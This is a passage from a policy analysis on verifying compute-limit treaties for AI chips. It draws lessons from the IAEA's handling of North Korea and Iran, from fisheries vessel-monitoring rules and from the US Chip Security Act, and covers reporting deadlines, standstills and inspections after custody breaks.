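The inspectors thought two more sites at Yongbyon were connected with nuclear waste and might explain the mismatch. In September they briefly visited one of them, a building under military control that appeared to have a single storey. They later received information that it also had an underground level they had not seen. North Korea refused to let them return, objecting that both sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. It later said the United States had fabricated this intelligence.

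On 9 February 1993, after months of letters and meetings, Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites. Talks in Vienna later that month made no real progress. On 25 February the Board declared access "essential and urgent" and asked North Korea to respond without delay, but set it no deadline. The Board told Blix to report back within a month.

Blix proposed that a team arrive on 16 March. On 10 March North Korea put off a decision because the United States and South Korea had resumed a joint military exercise and the North had declared a "state of semi-war". Blix replied that this did not suspend the safeguards agreement. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, blaming the exercise and the Board's resolution. Because withdrawal requires three months' notice, the inspectors' legal rights remained in force. The Board confirmed this on 18 March and arranged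 to hear from Blix again on 31 March.

He used the extra time to offer talks on protecting military secrets at the two sites, as long as inspectors could still take samples. He also warned that without access he would have to report non-compliance. North Korea replied on 30 March that it was willing to consult about the agreement in general but would not discuss special inspections.

In the IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993), the Board found in separate paragraphs that North Korea was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. The Board did not find that North Korea had diverted any plutonium, and it did not need to. Blix had based his report of non-compliance on North Korea's written refusal of access, and he gave the same refusal as the reason the IAEA could not verify. Because the Board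 had declared access essential and urgent, it only had to establish whether inspectors had been let in, which was easier than establishing what had happened to the plutonium.

### What the deadline achieved

After about seven months of inconclusive exchanges, the deadline brought them to an end in five weeks. Until late February, North Korea could keep offering meetings and partial explanations without refusing outright. Once the Board had set a date for its next discussion, another offer to consult was no longer enough. The Board made its findings 51 days after Blix's formal request, and the UN Security Council (1993) adopted a resolution on the matter on 11 May.

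The deadline did not get inspectors into the two sites, and it is hard to know whether it also provoked North Korea's withdrawal announcement. North Korea cited both the resolution and the military exercise as causes, but it had been resisting the visits before either. A more patient Board might have kept North Korea talking, although the previous seven months of talks had not gotten inspectors in.

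North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but in the spring of 1994 it began unloading fuel from the reactor without letting the IAEA do its standard checks. The fuel was evidence of how the reactor had been run, and so of how much plutonium North Korea might have. According to UNIDIR, the Board concluded in June that North Korea was preventing inspectors from verifying the history of the reactor core. This evidence had not been preserved, even though the previous year's findings had brought the case before the Security Council.

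The original question therefore remained unanswered. In a later statement, quoted in *Completion of inspections urged*, the Security Council expressed concern that the IAEA was still "unable to draw conclusions" about diversion. North Korea's October 1994 agreement with the United States froze the reactor and related plants under IAEA monitoring, but it collapsed in 2002. That December, North Korea disabled the seals and cameras, as the IAEA recorded in *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

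### From plutonium to chips

Much of the nuclear material that inspectors check is powder, liquid or gas, which they have to weigh and sample. North Korea's agreement defines a physical inventory as a sum of measurements and estimates, and calls the difference between that sum and the books "material unaccounted for". A small difference may be only measurement error. Inspectors can count chips, so a host that is 60 chips short of an accurate register cannot attribute the shortfall to measurement error.

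A chip inspectorate should therefore rarely need a finding that it cannot verify to deal with missing chips. If the treaty requires the host to keep the chips in place, the inspectorate can prove a breach by recounting them and finding a shortage. The finding would be more useful when the doubt is about what happened while nobody was watching, as in the nine dark days of the storage example. The negotiators wrote paragraph 19 for this kind of doubt.

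Past use may be harder to establish for chips than for plutonium. Samples from North Korea contradicted its account, but a chip removed for nine days and then returned may hold no comparable record. Inspectors would therefore depend more on logs, witnesses and any surviving monitoring.

Some of the nuclear wording would work well in a chip treaty. Carlson defines diversion as use for a prohibited purpose, whether or not anyone moves the material. A chip treaty needs a definition at least that broad, because a host could misuse chips without removing them from their racks. The phrase "purposes unknown" would also help, since inspectors could rarely show which model someone had trained on a missing chip.

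The dispute between Joyner and his critics matters less for a break in chip custody. The missing chips were already on the register, so inspectors could ask about them even on Joyner's narrow reading. Drafters should still state whether the inspectorate may look for undeclared chips, because the nuclear agreements were ambiguous enough about undeclared material that governments argued over it for decades.

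The Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide, and the same duty in a chip treaty would protect an honest host. In the storage example, 1,800 of the 2,000 chips were behind intact seals. If those seals were reliable, the council could limit its finding to the other 200.

The IAEA also applies a size threshold to discrepancies. It classes a discrepancy as a possible anomaly, and refers it to the Director General, when it involves a "significant quantity" of material, such as the 8 kilograms of plutonium mentioned above. For chips, the threshold would be a number of H100-equivalents, with a running total for each host.

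Voting rules are a bigger obstacle. No government on the IAEA's Board has a veto, so governments friendly to North Korea could not have blocked the findings alone. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China vetoes, so copying paragraph 19 into it would give the council a useful power over every country except those two.

The nuclear timetable would also be too slow for AI chips. At the rate assumed in the storage example, 200 chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations in the 51 days between Blix's request and the Board's findings, roughly a third of the draft's threshold for a banned training run. If the count starts in July 1992, when the mismatch first appeared, the chips would have passed the threshold before the Board voted.

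## What happened after the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium?

Until June 2025, the IAEA could account for nearly all of the most dangerous part of Iran's declared uranium, whereas North Korea never gave inspectors a record they could trust. Then a war ended the IAEA's record in a day. That makes Iran the closest nuclear parallel to a break in chip custody, though an awkward one, because the United States helped cause the break and now leads the demands for access.

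### Two findings on the eve of the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the Board ruled on an older dispute. Since 2019 inspectors had been asking Iran to explain particles of man-made uranium at places it had never declared. The IAEA's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), names three such places and links them to an organised programme that ran until the early 2000s. At one of them, Turquzabad, Iran kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment until 2018. Someone then removed items, and the IAEA does not know where they went. Iran maintained that it had declared everything.

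The Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over these sites. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It told Iran to explain the particles, locate the missing material and equipment, and let inspectors in "without delay", but set no deadline. It had made similar demands in five resolutions since 2020. The Board put off deciding when to report to the Security Council.

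Neither finding was based on a loss of access to Iran's declared stockpile. The resolution expressed concern about how fast the stockpile was growing, but inspectors were still checking it.

On the same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel started bombing that day.

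### Almost ten tonnes without a current record

Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. It assessed that the attacks affected seven facilities that had held declared nuclear material.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent that counts as weapons grade. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, so the starting figure is good, but only for that day.

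The IAEA reported on 12 November 2025 that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the affected facilities. According to its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), it no longer knows the amount, forms or location of Iran's enriched uranium, including the material enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA has said it believes that more than 200 kg of the 60 per cent material remains at one site, but it has not been able to check.

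Satellite pictures were a poor substitute for inspection. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 per cent and up to 60 per cent. The IAEA could not tell from the pictures what the vehicles were carrying.

The new plant at Isfahan is a worse case because inspectors have never visited it, so there is no earlier record to restore. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

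### What the Cairo agreement delivered

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency asked Iran for a special report on the enriched uranium. On 30 July it reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, so a check was already overdue. But that month is the IAEA's own target, and missing it had no automatic consequence for Iran.

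Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September. It set out procedures for inspections at all declared facilities, and Iran promised a report on the damaged ones "at the earliest possible time". When the IAEA gave notice of visits to undamaged sites in Tehran and Isfahan over the next two days, Iran at first let inspectors into only one of them, a research reactor in Tehran. On 11 November, Iran wrote that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council. By 12 November, inspectors had reached seven of the 13 undamaged facilities and none of the damaged ones, and the promised report had not arrived.

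The Board adopted its next resolution on 20 November, by 19 votes to three with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). The text published by the IAEA demanded precise information on Iran's nuclear material and facilities "without delay" and full access to verify it, but again set no deadline. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day. It had already declared the agreement void but had not formally told the IAEA, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

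Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, had warned the Board that the resolution would harm cooperation. The agreement did end, but inspectors kept visiting undamaged sites. By late February 2026 they had been to every undamaged facility except an unfinished power plant that held no nuclear material. At the damaged sites, the agreement had produced nothing in the 72 days it lasted, so inspectors lost little there when it ended.

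### Letters, and a second war

*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 27 February 2026) describes the exchange of letters that followed. On 29 January the agency warned that without reports and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted. Iran answered on 2 February that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow further cooperation. Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make cooperation conditional on the end of perceived threats.

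The IAEA also offered Iran an easier first step. Before visiting the new Isfahan plant, inspectors could review the plant's design information at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, away from any bombed tunnel. The agency repeated this offer on 18 February. Ten days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA halted inspections a second time.

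This second interruption extended the break to more sites. In February the IAEA had said it could not verify the size of the stockpile "at the affected facilities". Its June report dropped that qualifier because inspectors had also lost access to the undamaged sites, except the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they visited on 1–3 June.

On 10 June 2026 the Board adopted another resolution, by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions. In the text published by the IAEA, the Board regretted that Iran had failed to remedy its non-compliance over the past year. For the first time, it counted the lack of information and access needed to verify declared material as part of that failure. It told Iran to provide complete inventories and let inspectors check them, again "without delay".

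### Two disputes under one heading

By then the Board was dealing with two separate disputes, and accounts of the case often run them together.

| | Undeclared sites | Declared stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| What is in doubt | What became of material and equipment from an old programme | The size, composition and location of the enriched uranium |
| When the Board acted | Non-compliance finding on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks | Added on 10 June 2026 to Iran's failure to remedy its non-compliance |
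| Iran's answer | It has declared everything, and the Board closed past issues in 2015 | The attacks caused the break and made inspection impracticable |

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. Murphy treats the two disputes separately.

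The Board's wording contributes to the confusion. In June 2026 it recalled the old finding and attached the new complaint about declared material to it, rather than making a separate finding. It also repeated, almost word for word, that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. That statement was true both times, but in 2025 the doubt came from unexplained particles and missing equipment, while in 2026 it extended to almost ten tonnes of uranium.

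Iranian Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said there was no basis for a referral because the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, IntelliNews reported. That defence cannot apply to the finding the Board made before the attacks, but it may apply, at least in part, to the lack of access to declared material. Because the Board had joined the two complaints, Iran could use its defence to the second to answer the first, and the Board never had to decide how far the attacks excused Iran.

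### Fifteen months to put things right

The United States, Britain, France and Germany, the sponsors of the September 2026 resolution, accepted that the finding of non-compliance required the Board to report to the Security Council. Their joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists the times the Board postponed that report.

| Board session | Months since the finding | Report to the Security Council | Vote on that session's resolution (for–against–abstaining) |
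|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0 | Deferred to give Iran more time | Finding adopted |
| September 2025 | 3 | Deferred | – |
| November 2025 | 5 | Not made | 19–3–12 |
| March 2026 | 9 | Deferred | – |
| June 2026 | 12 | Not made | 21–3–10 |
| September 2026 | 15 | Requested | 23–3–8 |

Russia, China and Niger cast the three votes against in November 2025 and September 2026, and also in June 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026).

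In effect, Iran had a cure period. It knew what it had to do and that a report would follow if it didn't, but it did not know when. The period turned out to be 454 days. At each session Iran had good reason to expect another extension, and it got one every time until September 2026.

The sponsors argued that the Board's patience had not improved cooperation at any point. They said Iran had provided no access to any nuclear facility in the last reporting period before the vote. They were right about the damaged sites, where Iran never let inspectors in. But access to the undamaged sites grew from September 2025 to February 2026 and collapsed after the second round of attacks, which had nothing to do with the Board's patience. Delay may also have helped the sponsors, who gained four votes between November and September, although they already had a comfortable majority.

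A deadline might not have changed Iran's behaviour much either, because referral to the Security Council was a weak consequence. The referral imposed no new sanctions, and Russia and China could veto any. UN sanctions had already returned in 2025 by a separate route. The Council also learned nothing new from the referral, since it was already receiving the IAEA's regular reports on Iran.

In an October address to the Security Council, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan. At the Board's session the following week, the four sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Grossi told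 the Board that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at Bushehr. Ten weeks after the referral, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed facilities.

### Is Iran to blame?

Najafi (2025) gives Iran's fullest defence in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*. He argued that Israel and the United States had caused the break in custody, and that the IAEA had itself decided to stop inspecting and withdraw its staff. He said nobody had ever attacked safeguarded facilities containing nuclear material in this way, so there was no precedent for what a state owed inspectors afterwards. The damaged sites were probably contaminated inside and more attacks were threatened, so in his view it was not safe to send in even Iranian technicians. He said inspection requires a minimum of physical security, which Iran no longer had. He also complained that the sponsors'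 draft did not mention the attacks, although one of the attackers was its main sponsor.

Much of this is true. The IAEA confirmed the order of events in its reports and called the situation unprecedented. The danger also continued into 2026. In the week of the September 2026 vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran called it "irrational" to expect normal inspections in such conditions, according to PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

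The sponsors replied that inspectors were ready to return at short notice. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) spoke for the four governments and cited the IAEA's view that there was "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep inspectors out. That assurance covers hazards such as radiation, but not the risk that someone will bomb the building while inspectors are inside. The IAEA had already stopped work twice because of bombing.

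Iran's argument is much weaker as a reason for not filing reports. A government can still write down where its newest enrichment plant is, even if an attack has made a tunnel too dangerous to enter. Najafi's point about technicians could explain why a report had gaps, but not why Iran sent no report at all.

He also overstated Iran's cooperation when he told the Board on 20 November 2025 that Iran had given inspectors access to every undamaged facility. By the IAEA's own count eight days earlier, inspectors had been to only seven of the 13, and Iran had still not opened two of the other six to them by 29 January.

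Iran's position also mixes inability with unwillingness. In September 2026 Najafi called safe access "materially impossible". Two weeks later President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. The statements are compatible, since an agreement might stop the attacks. But Pezeshkian's offer also makes verification something to bargain over, when Iran is already obliged to accept it.

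Arguably, Iran did not cause the loss of continuity but is responsible for much of its length. The IAEA's Board never had to divide responsibility between the attack and Iran's later silence, because it had no procedure for doing so.

### Drafting for a break that someone else causes

A chip agreement could easily produce the same sequence. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows member states, as a last resort, to strike AI hardware in another country. Suppose a member state bombs the warehouse in the storage example, destroying the cameras and some of the 2,000 chips, and then demands to know where the rest are. Under the draft's rule on broken chips, every chip would still count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, which they could not do during a war.

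The drafters should therefore decide in advance who judges when a damaged site is safe to enter. The inspectorate is a better choice than the host, which has an interest in calling the site unsafe, or the attacker, which has an interest in calling it safe. Any state using force should also have to guarantee inspectors safe passage. Otherwise that state can create the danger that keeps inspectors out and then blame the host for their absence.

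The treaty should list the host's duties separately, so that an excuse for one doesn't cover them all. A host that cannot open a collapsed store can still send a written account of what was in it, hand over door logs kept elsewhere, and admit inspectors to its other warehouses. Iran's case would have been much easier to judge if each duty had had its own deadline. By the end of the summer of 2025, the Board could have recorded that visits to the bombed sites were excused for the time being but that the written report was late.

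Each break also needs its own finding. In the storage example, the finding would cover the two containers, the 200 chips and the nine days, and list what the host must produce to close the matter. If the same host is already suspected of running a secret data centre, that dispute should stay in a separate finding. The host can then clear itself of one charge without settling the other, but cannot use a good defence to one as an answer to both.

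The Board's deferrals suggest a simple change in procedure. The Board sent nothing to the Security Council until a majority voted to do so. A chip treaty could instead require that the report be sent automatically on a fixed date unless its council voted for an extension with a new date. The choice of default matters even more where members have vetoes. If the council in the draft by Scher and colleagues needed consensus to send a report, either the United States or China could delay it forever, whereas requiring consensus for an extension would let either country end the delay.

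The speed of AI chips makes an open-ended delay riskier. At the rate assumed in the storage example, 200 missing chips running for 454 days could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the draft's threshold for a banned training run.

A rigid deadline would have had its own problems in Iran. A 90-day deadline starting from the June 2025 finding would have expired on 10 September, one day after Grossi and Araghchi signed the Cairo agreement. The Board would have had to choose between punishing Iran just after it promised to cooperate and extending the deadline because of a promise that Iran later broke. A treaty could avoid that choice by granting short extensions only for steps the host has already taken, such as delivering an inventory or opening an undamaged site.

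Iran declared the plant at Isfahan before inspectors had seen it, and a day later nobody could establish what was there. To guard against this at new data centres, a host should have to give the exact location when it declares a site, and should not move chips in until inspectors have made a first visit. If the site is then lost to fire or war, the inspectorate will at least have a list of serial numbers. That list would stay useful for longer than the IAEA's figures for Iran, because uranium can be blended or enriched further until the old entries no longer describe it, whereas a chip recovered from the site can be matched to its entry in the register if its markings survive.

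## How soon must the host report a break, and what must stop meanwhile?

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets periods for planned moves and register updates, but none for reporting a custody break. Drafters could borrow one from nuclear safeguards or high-seas fisheries, which already require prompt reports of problems, or from a rule Congress is considering for AI chips. These rules differ most in which event starts the reporting period.

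### When nuclear material may be missing

Paragraph 68 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model safeguards agreement, requires a state to send a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident leads it to believe that it may have lost more material than an agreed limit, or if containment has unexpectedly changed so much that someone could have removed material without permission.

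The containment trigger suits chips better because it does not depend on what the host believes. A host can always claim that it never suspected a loss, but it cannot easily explain away a broken seal. However, the wording leaves out surveillance, so in the storage example the host would probably have to report the broken seals but might not have to report the nine days without cameras. A chip treaty should name both containment and surveillance in its trigger.

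The model agreement leaves the exact reporting period to a second document. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (1974), a template for the detailed terms that each state settles with the agency, gives the state 72 hours "following the reported event" to report by cable, telex or telephone, with a letter to follow. The state must report immediately once it knows that material may have gone missing during an international transfer. It must answer questions about a special report immediately or as soon as possible, but has 30 days to clarify an ordinary accounting report.

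A treaty binds governments, but the person who finds a broken seal usually works for a company. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addresses this with *§ 75.36 Special reports*, which requires a company whose site is under IAEA safeguards to telephone the NRC immediately if it loses more material than the limit in its licence, or if containment changes unexpectedly. Each host in a chip treaty would need a similar domestic rule. Without one, a government could miss its deadline because the company had not told it about the break.

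### What should start the clock?

Read literally, the IAEA's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from the event. If someone broke the two seals in the storage example on the first evening, the host would have until the fourth evening to report, about a day after its guard noticed. If the guard had noticed on the fifth day, the deadline would already have passed. The bigger problem is that the cameras were dark, so nobody may ever learn when the seals broke or when the 72 hours ended.

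A reporting period that starts at detection is fairer to an honest host, but it gives hosts a reason not to look for breaks. It also depends on when the guard saw the seals, which only the host knows.

Drafters could instead start the clock when the host should have detected the break, using a schedule of checks to set that time. If the treaty required guards to check every seal daily and log the result, a broken seal would count as detected at the next scheduled check, whether or not anyone carried it out. Seals broken on the first evening would count as detected on the second day. The guard's discovery on the third day would then show that someone had skipped a check or falsified the log.

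The reporting period should depend on how much computing the chips could do in it. At the rate assumed earlier, 200 H100s would need about 35 hours to reach 10²² operations, the draft's threshold for requiring approval. They could not reach it in 24 hours, but could do about twice that many operations in 72. All 2,000 chips together would pass the threshold in about three and a half hours, and guards, managers and officials are unlikely to pass a report up to the inspectorate reliably in that time. Large sites therefore need an alarm that alerts the inspectorate automatically.

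### Fishing vessels that go silent

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages tuna and other migratory fish, already sets deadlines for reporting and stopping work when tracking fails. It requires vessels on the high seas to carry a satellite transmitter. Under the WCPFC's *CMM 2014-02 9a VMS SSPs 5.4*, the secretariat tries to restore the signal when two scheduled positions in a row fail to arrive. If it cannot, it notifies the flag state, the country whose flag the vessel flies. The flag state then orders the master to report the vessel's position manually every six hours. If the automatic signal is not back within 30 days, the vessel must stop fishing, stow its gear and return to port.

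The WCPFC's *Standards, Specifications and Procedures (SSP) for the Fishing Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026), in the version the secretariat circulated in August 2026, also lets the flag state add 15 days in exceptional circumstances, such as a satellite fault. The master must then report every four hours, and the flag state must explain the extension.

In Antarctic waters, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) allows longer for repairs. Its *Conservation Measure 10-04* (2022) requires vessels to report their positions hourly. After a failure, they must report manually every four hours and have a working transmitter within two months. If the secretariat receives no data for 48 hours, it notifies the flag state, which has seven working days to explain.

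| Rule | What starts the clock | First report | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA template, ordinary case | The event | Within 72 hours | A letter, and clarifications on request |
| IAEA template, international transfer | The state learns of the incident | Immediately | A letter, and clarifications on request |
| NRC, for operators | Loss above a limit, or changed containment | Immediately, by telephone | – |
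| WCPFC | The flag state's order, after two missed positions | Every 6 hours | Signal restored within 30 days, or a return to port |
| CCAMLR | The transmitter's failure | Every 4 hours | Repair within two months |

If the time limit runs from a missed signal, nobody has to prove what the crew knew. An earlier CCAMLR rule ran from when someone detected the failure or gave notice of it, but the current measure drops that wording. The WCPFC's rule is looser, because manual reporting begins only after the secretariat has "exhausted all reasonable steps" to restore the signal, with no limit on how long that may take. A chip treaty should count from the missed signal.

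A chip treaty should not copy the repair periods used for fishing vessels. They let a vessel with a dead transmitter go on fishing for weeks while its own master's reports are the only evidence of its position. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) can allow 45 days, which is almost as long as the IAEA's Board took in the North Korea case and would be too slow for chips.

### What American law may soon require

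The nearest equivalent for AI chips is the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of exported chips. The 2025 text published by the House Select Committee on China would require a company with an export licence to "promptly report" credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been tampered with. This duty would miss most custody breaks because it applies only when the company receives such information.

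The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a different version in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). It requires a report whenever a chip's security mechanisms "fail to confirm" that nobody has illegally diverted it, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Missing evidence is therefore enough to trigger a report, which is what a custody treaty needs. But the company first gets a "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism, and the Commerce Department would decide how long that is. Rehman also objects that the department would have a year to issue the reporting rule, up from 180 days in the original.

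The reporting duty may not survive, because a later version of the bill makes it optional. Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, offered that version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the department's final rule "may" include the reporting requirement, so the department could leave it out. The amendment also exempts chips inside the United States. A treaty could hardly do the same, since China would want to know about broken seals there.

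The bill allows inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, though there is some dispute about whether these would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

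As of early December 2026 the act was close to passing but was not yet law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). China's embassy had condemned the three bills in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Even if the stronger wording passes, the duty will fall on companies subject to US law, and no government will be obliged to report a break to another.

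### A short notice, then a full report

A fishing vessel's manual report has seven entries: identification number, name, date, time, latitude, longitude and what the vessel is doing. A first notice about chips could be almost as short. It would identify the site, the affected containers or racks, and the number of chips the register lists for them. It would state when monitoring last worked, when someone discovered the break and what the host has done to keep the scene undisturbed. The host should attach photographs of each container and seal to show their condition at a known time.

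The host should not have to explain the cause when it first reports the break. If it had to, it would delay the report until it had an explanation, and might then feel bound to defend a bad one.

The full report can follow about a week later, similar to the seven working days CCAMLR allows for an explanation. It would add door logs, guard rosters, power records, the names of everyone who had access, the likely cause and whatever the host still doesn't know. The IAEA's model agreement already requires operators to record what they did to establish the cause and size of an accidental loss. For chips, the report should also list serial numbers, but the host has to wait for an inspector before opening the containers to collect them.

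A small WCPFC rule is also worth copying. When a government reports a faulty transmitter, the secretariat must acknowledge the report, and a government that hears nothing within 72 hours must send it again. This avoids a later argument over whether the report arrived.

### Leaving the chips alone

Suppose the host telephones within an hour of finding the broken seals, and inspectors arrive two days later. If the host can use the store freely in the meantime, it can return chips it has borrowed or fill the gaps with replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro indictment. A dishonest host would have two days to do this and would still have a record of prompt reporting. An honest host can also weaken its own case, for example if the contractor pushes the containers back into line and destroys the marks that would have supported his story.

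The standstill should therefore begin as soon as the alarm sounds or anyone at the site learns of the break, without waiting for an order. Its basic rule is that the chips stay where they are. Under CCAMLR's rules, a ship whose transmitter stops working in port must likewise stay where it is until the signal returns. The treaty would need to let the host move the chips in a fire or flood, but require it to film the move.

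Running chips also have to stop work. A chip's working memory may hold the best evidence of its last job, but it empties when the power goes off. So the host could first cut the outside connections, then save a sealed copy of what the chips were running, and only then power them off.

The duty to preserve logs and video has to start at once too, since many camera systems record over old footage within weeks. The IAEA's model agreement requires states to keep their records for at least five years. The agency can ask for clarification of a special report only for as long as the state has to keep the relevant records, so a short retention period would also give inspectors less time to ask questions.

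Someone independent then has to close the store. A resident inspector could put temporary seals on the containers within hours. If the site has no resident inspector, the inspectorate could send the nearest available person to seal the door. The treaty has to grant the right to apply these seals in advance. Under the model nuclear agreement, the IAEA may apply seals only if the state has agreed to them in the subsidiary arrangements.

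Until the temporary seals are on, the standstill is only a promise by the host, because the cameras that would have checked it have failed. It still changes the legal position, because moving a container breaks the standstill, whether or not anyone can prove that a chip left the building. For example, the host has broken it if the host's photographs show two containers beside the fuse box and inspectors find them against the far wall.

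Huizenga's amendment provides for notice without this protection. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation. A company could report that it cannot confirm where a chip is, and the chip's user could keep using it.

A standstill costs little when chips are in storage but a lot when they are in use. If an H100 costs about $30,000 and lasts four years, 200 of them lose roughly $4,000 in value for each idle day. At a data centre with 100,000, the loss is about $2 million a day, which gives the host a strong reason not to report a break. The standstill should therefore cover only the chips whose record has broken, and inspectors should release each group as soon as they have checked it.

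### Why a host might keep quiet

If reporting a broken seal leads straight to an accusation, the host will be tempted to fit a new seal and hope nobody notices. If inspectors would discover half of all concealed breaks, the penalty for a discovered concealment has to be more than twice as severe as the consequences of reporting, or the host does better by staying silent. If they would discover one in ten, it has to be more than ten times as severe. It is easier to reach those ratios by keeping the consequences of reporting mild than by making penalties enormous. A host that promptly reports an innocent power cut should face an inspection and a repair bill, but no finding that it broke the treaty.

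This leniency should cover only the lapse in monitoring. If inspectors open the containers and find 60 chips missing, a prompt telephone report of the break should not excuse the loss.

A host that took the chips will probably not report at all, so the treaty also needs a separate penalty for late notice. The inspectorate could prove lateness from a skipped seal check, even if it never learned what had happened to the chips. Huizenga's amendment would similarly make breaking any reporting rule issued under it a violation of export control law. A charge of lateness would also have been appropriate for Iran's missing report.

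A host could abuse leniency by staging repeated small failures and reporting each on time. CCAMLR sensibly requires the flag state to investigate, and to have an official examine the unit for tampering, if a vessel's transmitter fails for 12 hours more than twice in a year. The WCPFC also gives its members a current list of vessels on manual reporting, with the time each has spent on it, so other governments can notice a pattern before anyone makes an accusation.

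The evidence that such leniency reduces concealment is weaker than the argument for it. The fisheries rules show that governments will accept graduated treatment, but not how many failures crews still hide. American aviation authorities waive penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent violations. Pilots have used the scheme for decades, which suggests that people will report mistakes when it is safe to do so, though a pilot has less to hide than a government with a secret programme. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess, which works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A government with broken seals faces no such pressure to confess first unless its guards or contractors can report directly to the inspectorate.

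### The storage example with a 24-hour deadline

An automatic alarm, daily seal checks, a 24-hour deadline and a standstill would change the course of the nine dark days. When the camera feed cut out, the alarm would alert the host and the inspectorate at the same time, and the standstill would begin. If someone broke the seals that evening, the guards should find them at the next day's check, and the host would have until the third day to send its notice and photographs. A resident inspector could put temporary seals on the two containers the same day.

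The unexplained period for the 200 chips would then shrink from nine days to about two, in which they could perform at most about 1.4 × 10²² operations instead of 6 × 10²². The contractor's story would also be easier to check. He would have needed permission to move the containers, so an innocent move would have left a dated request and a film of the work.

If the host said nothing until inspectors found the broken seals on the tenth day, its report would be seven days late, regardless of where the chips had been.

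## Who can order an inspection after a break, and how fast?

Prompt notice and a standstill preserve the evidence, but inspectors still have to examine it. Existing agreements differ on who can send inspectors when the host country objects. The IAEA must consult the host first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of another. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed up to 24 days for disputed requests.

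### When the IAEA needs a special inspection

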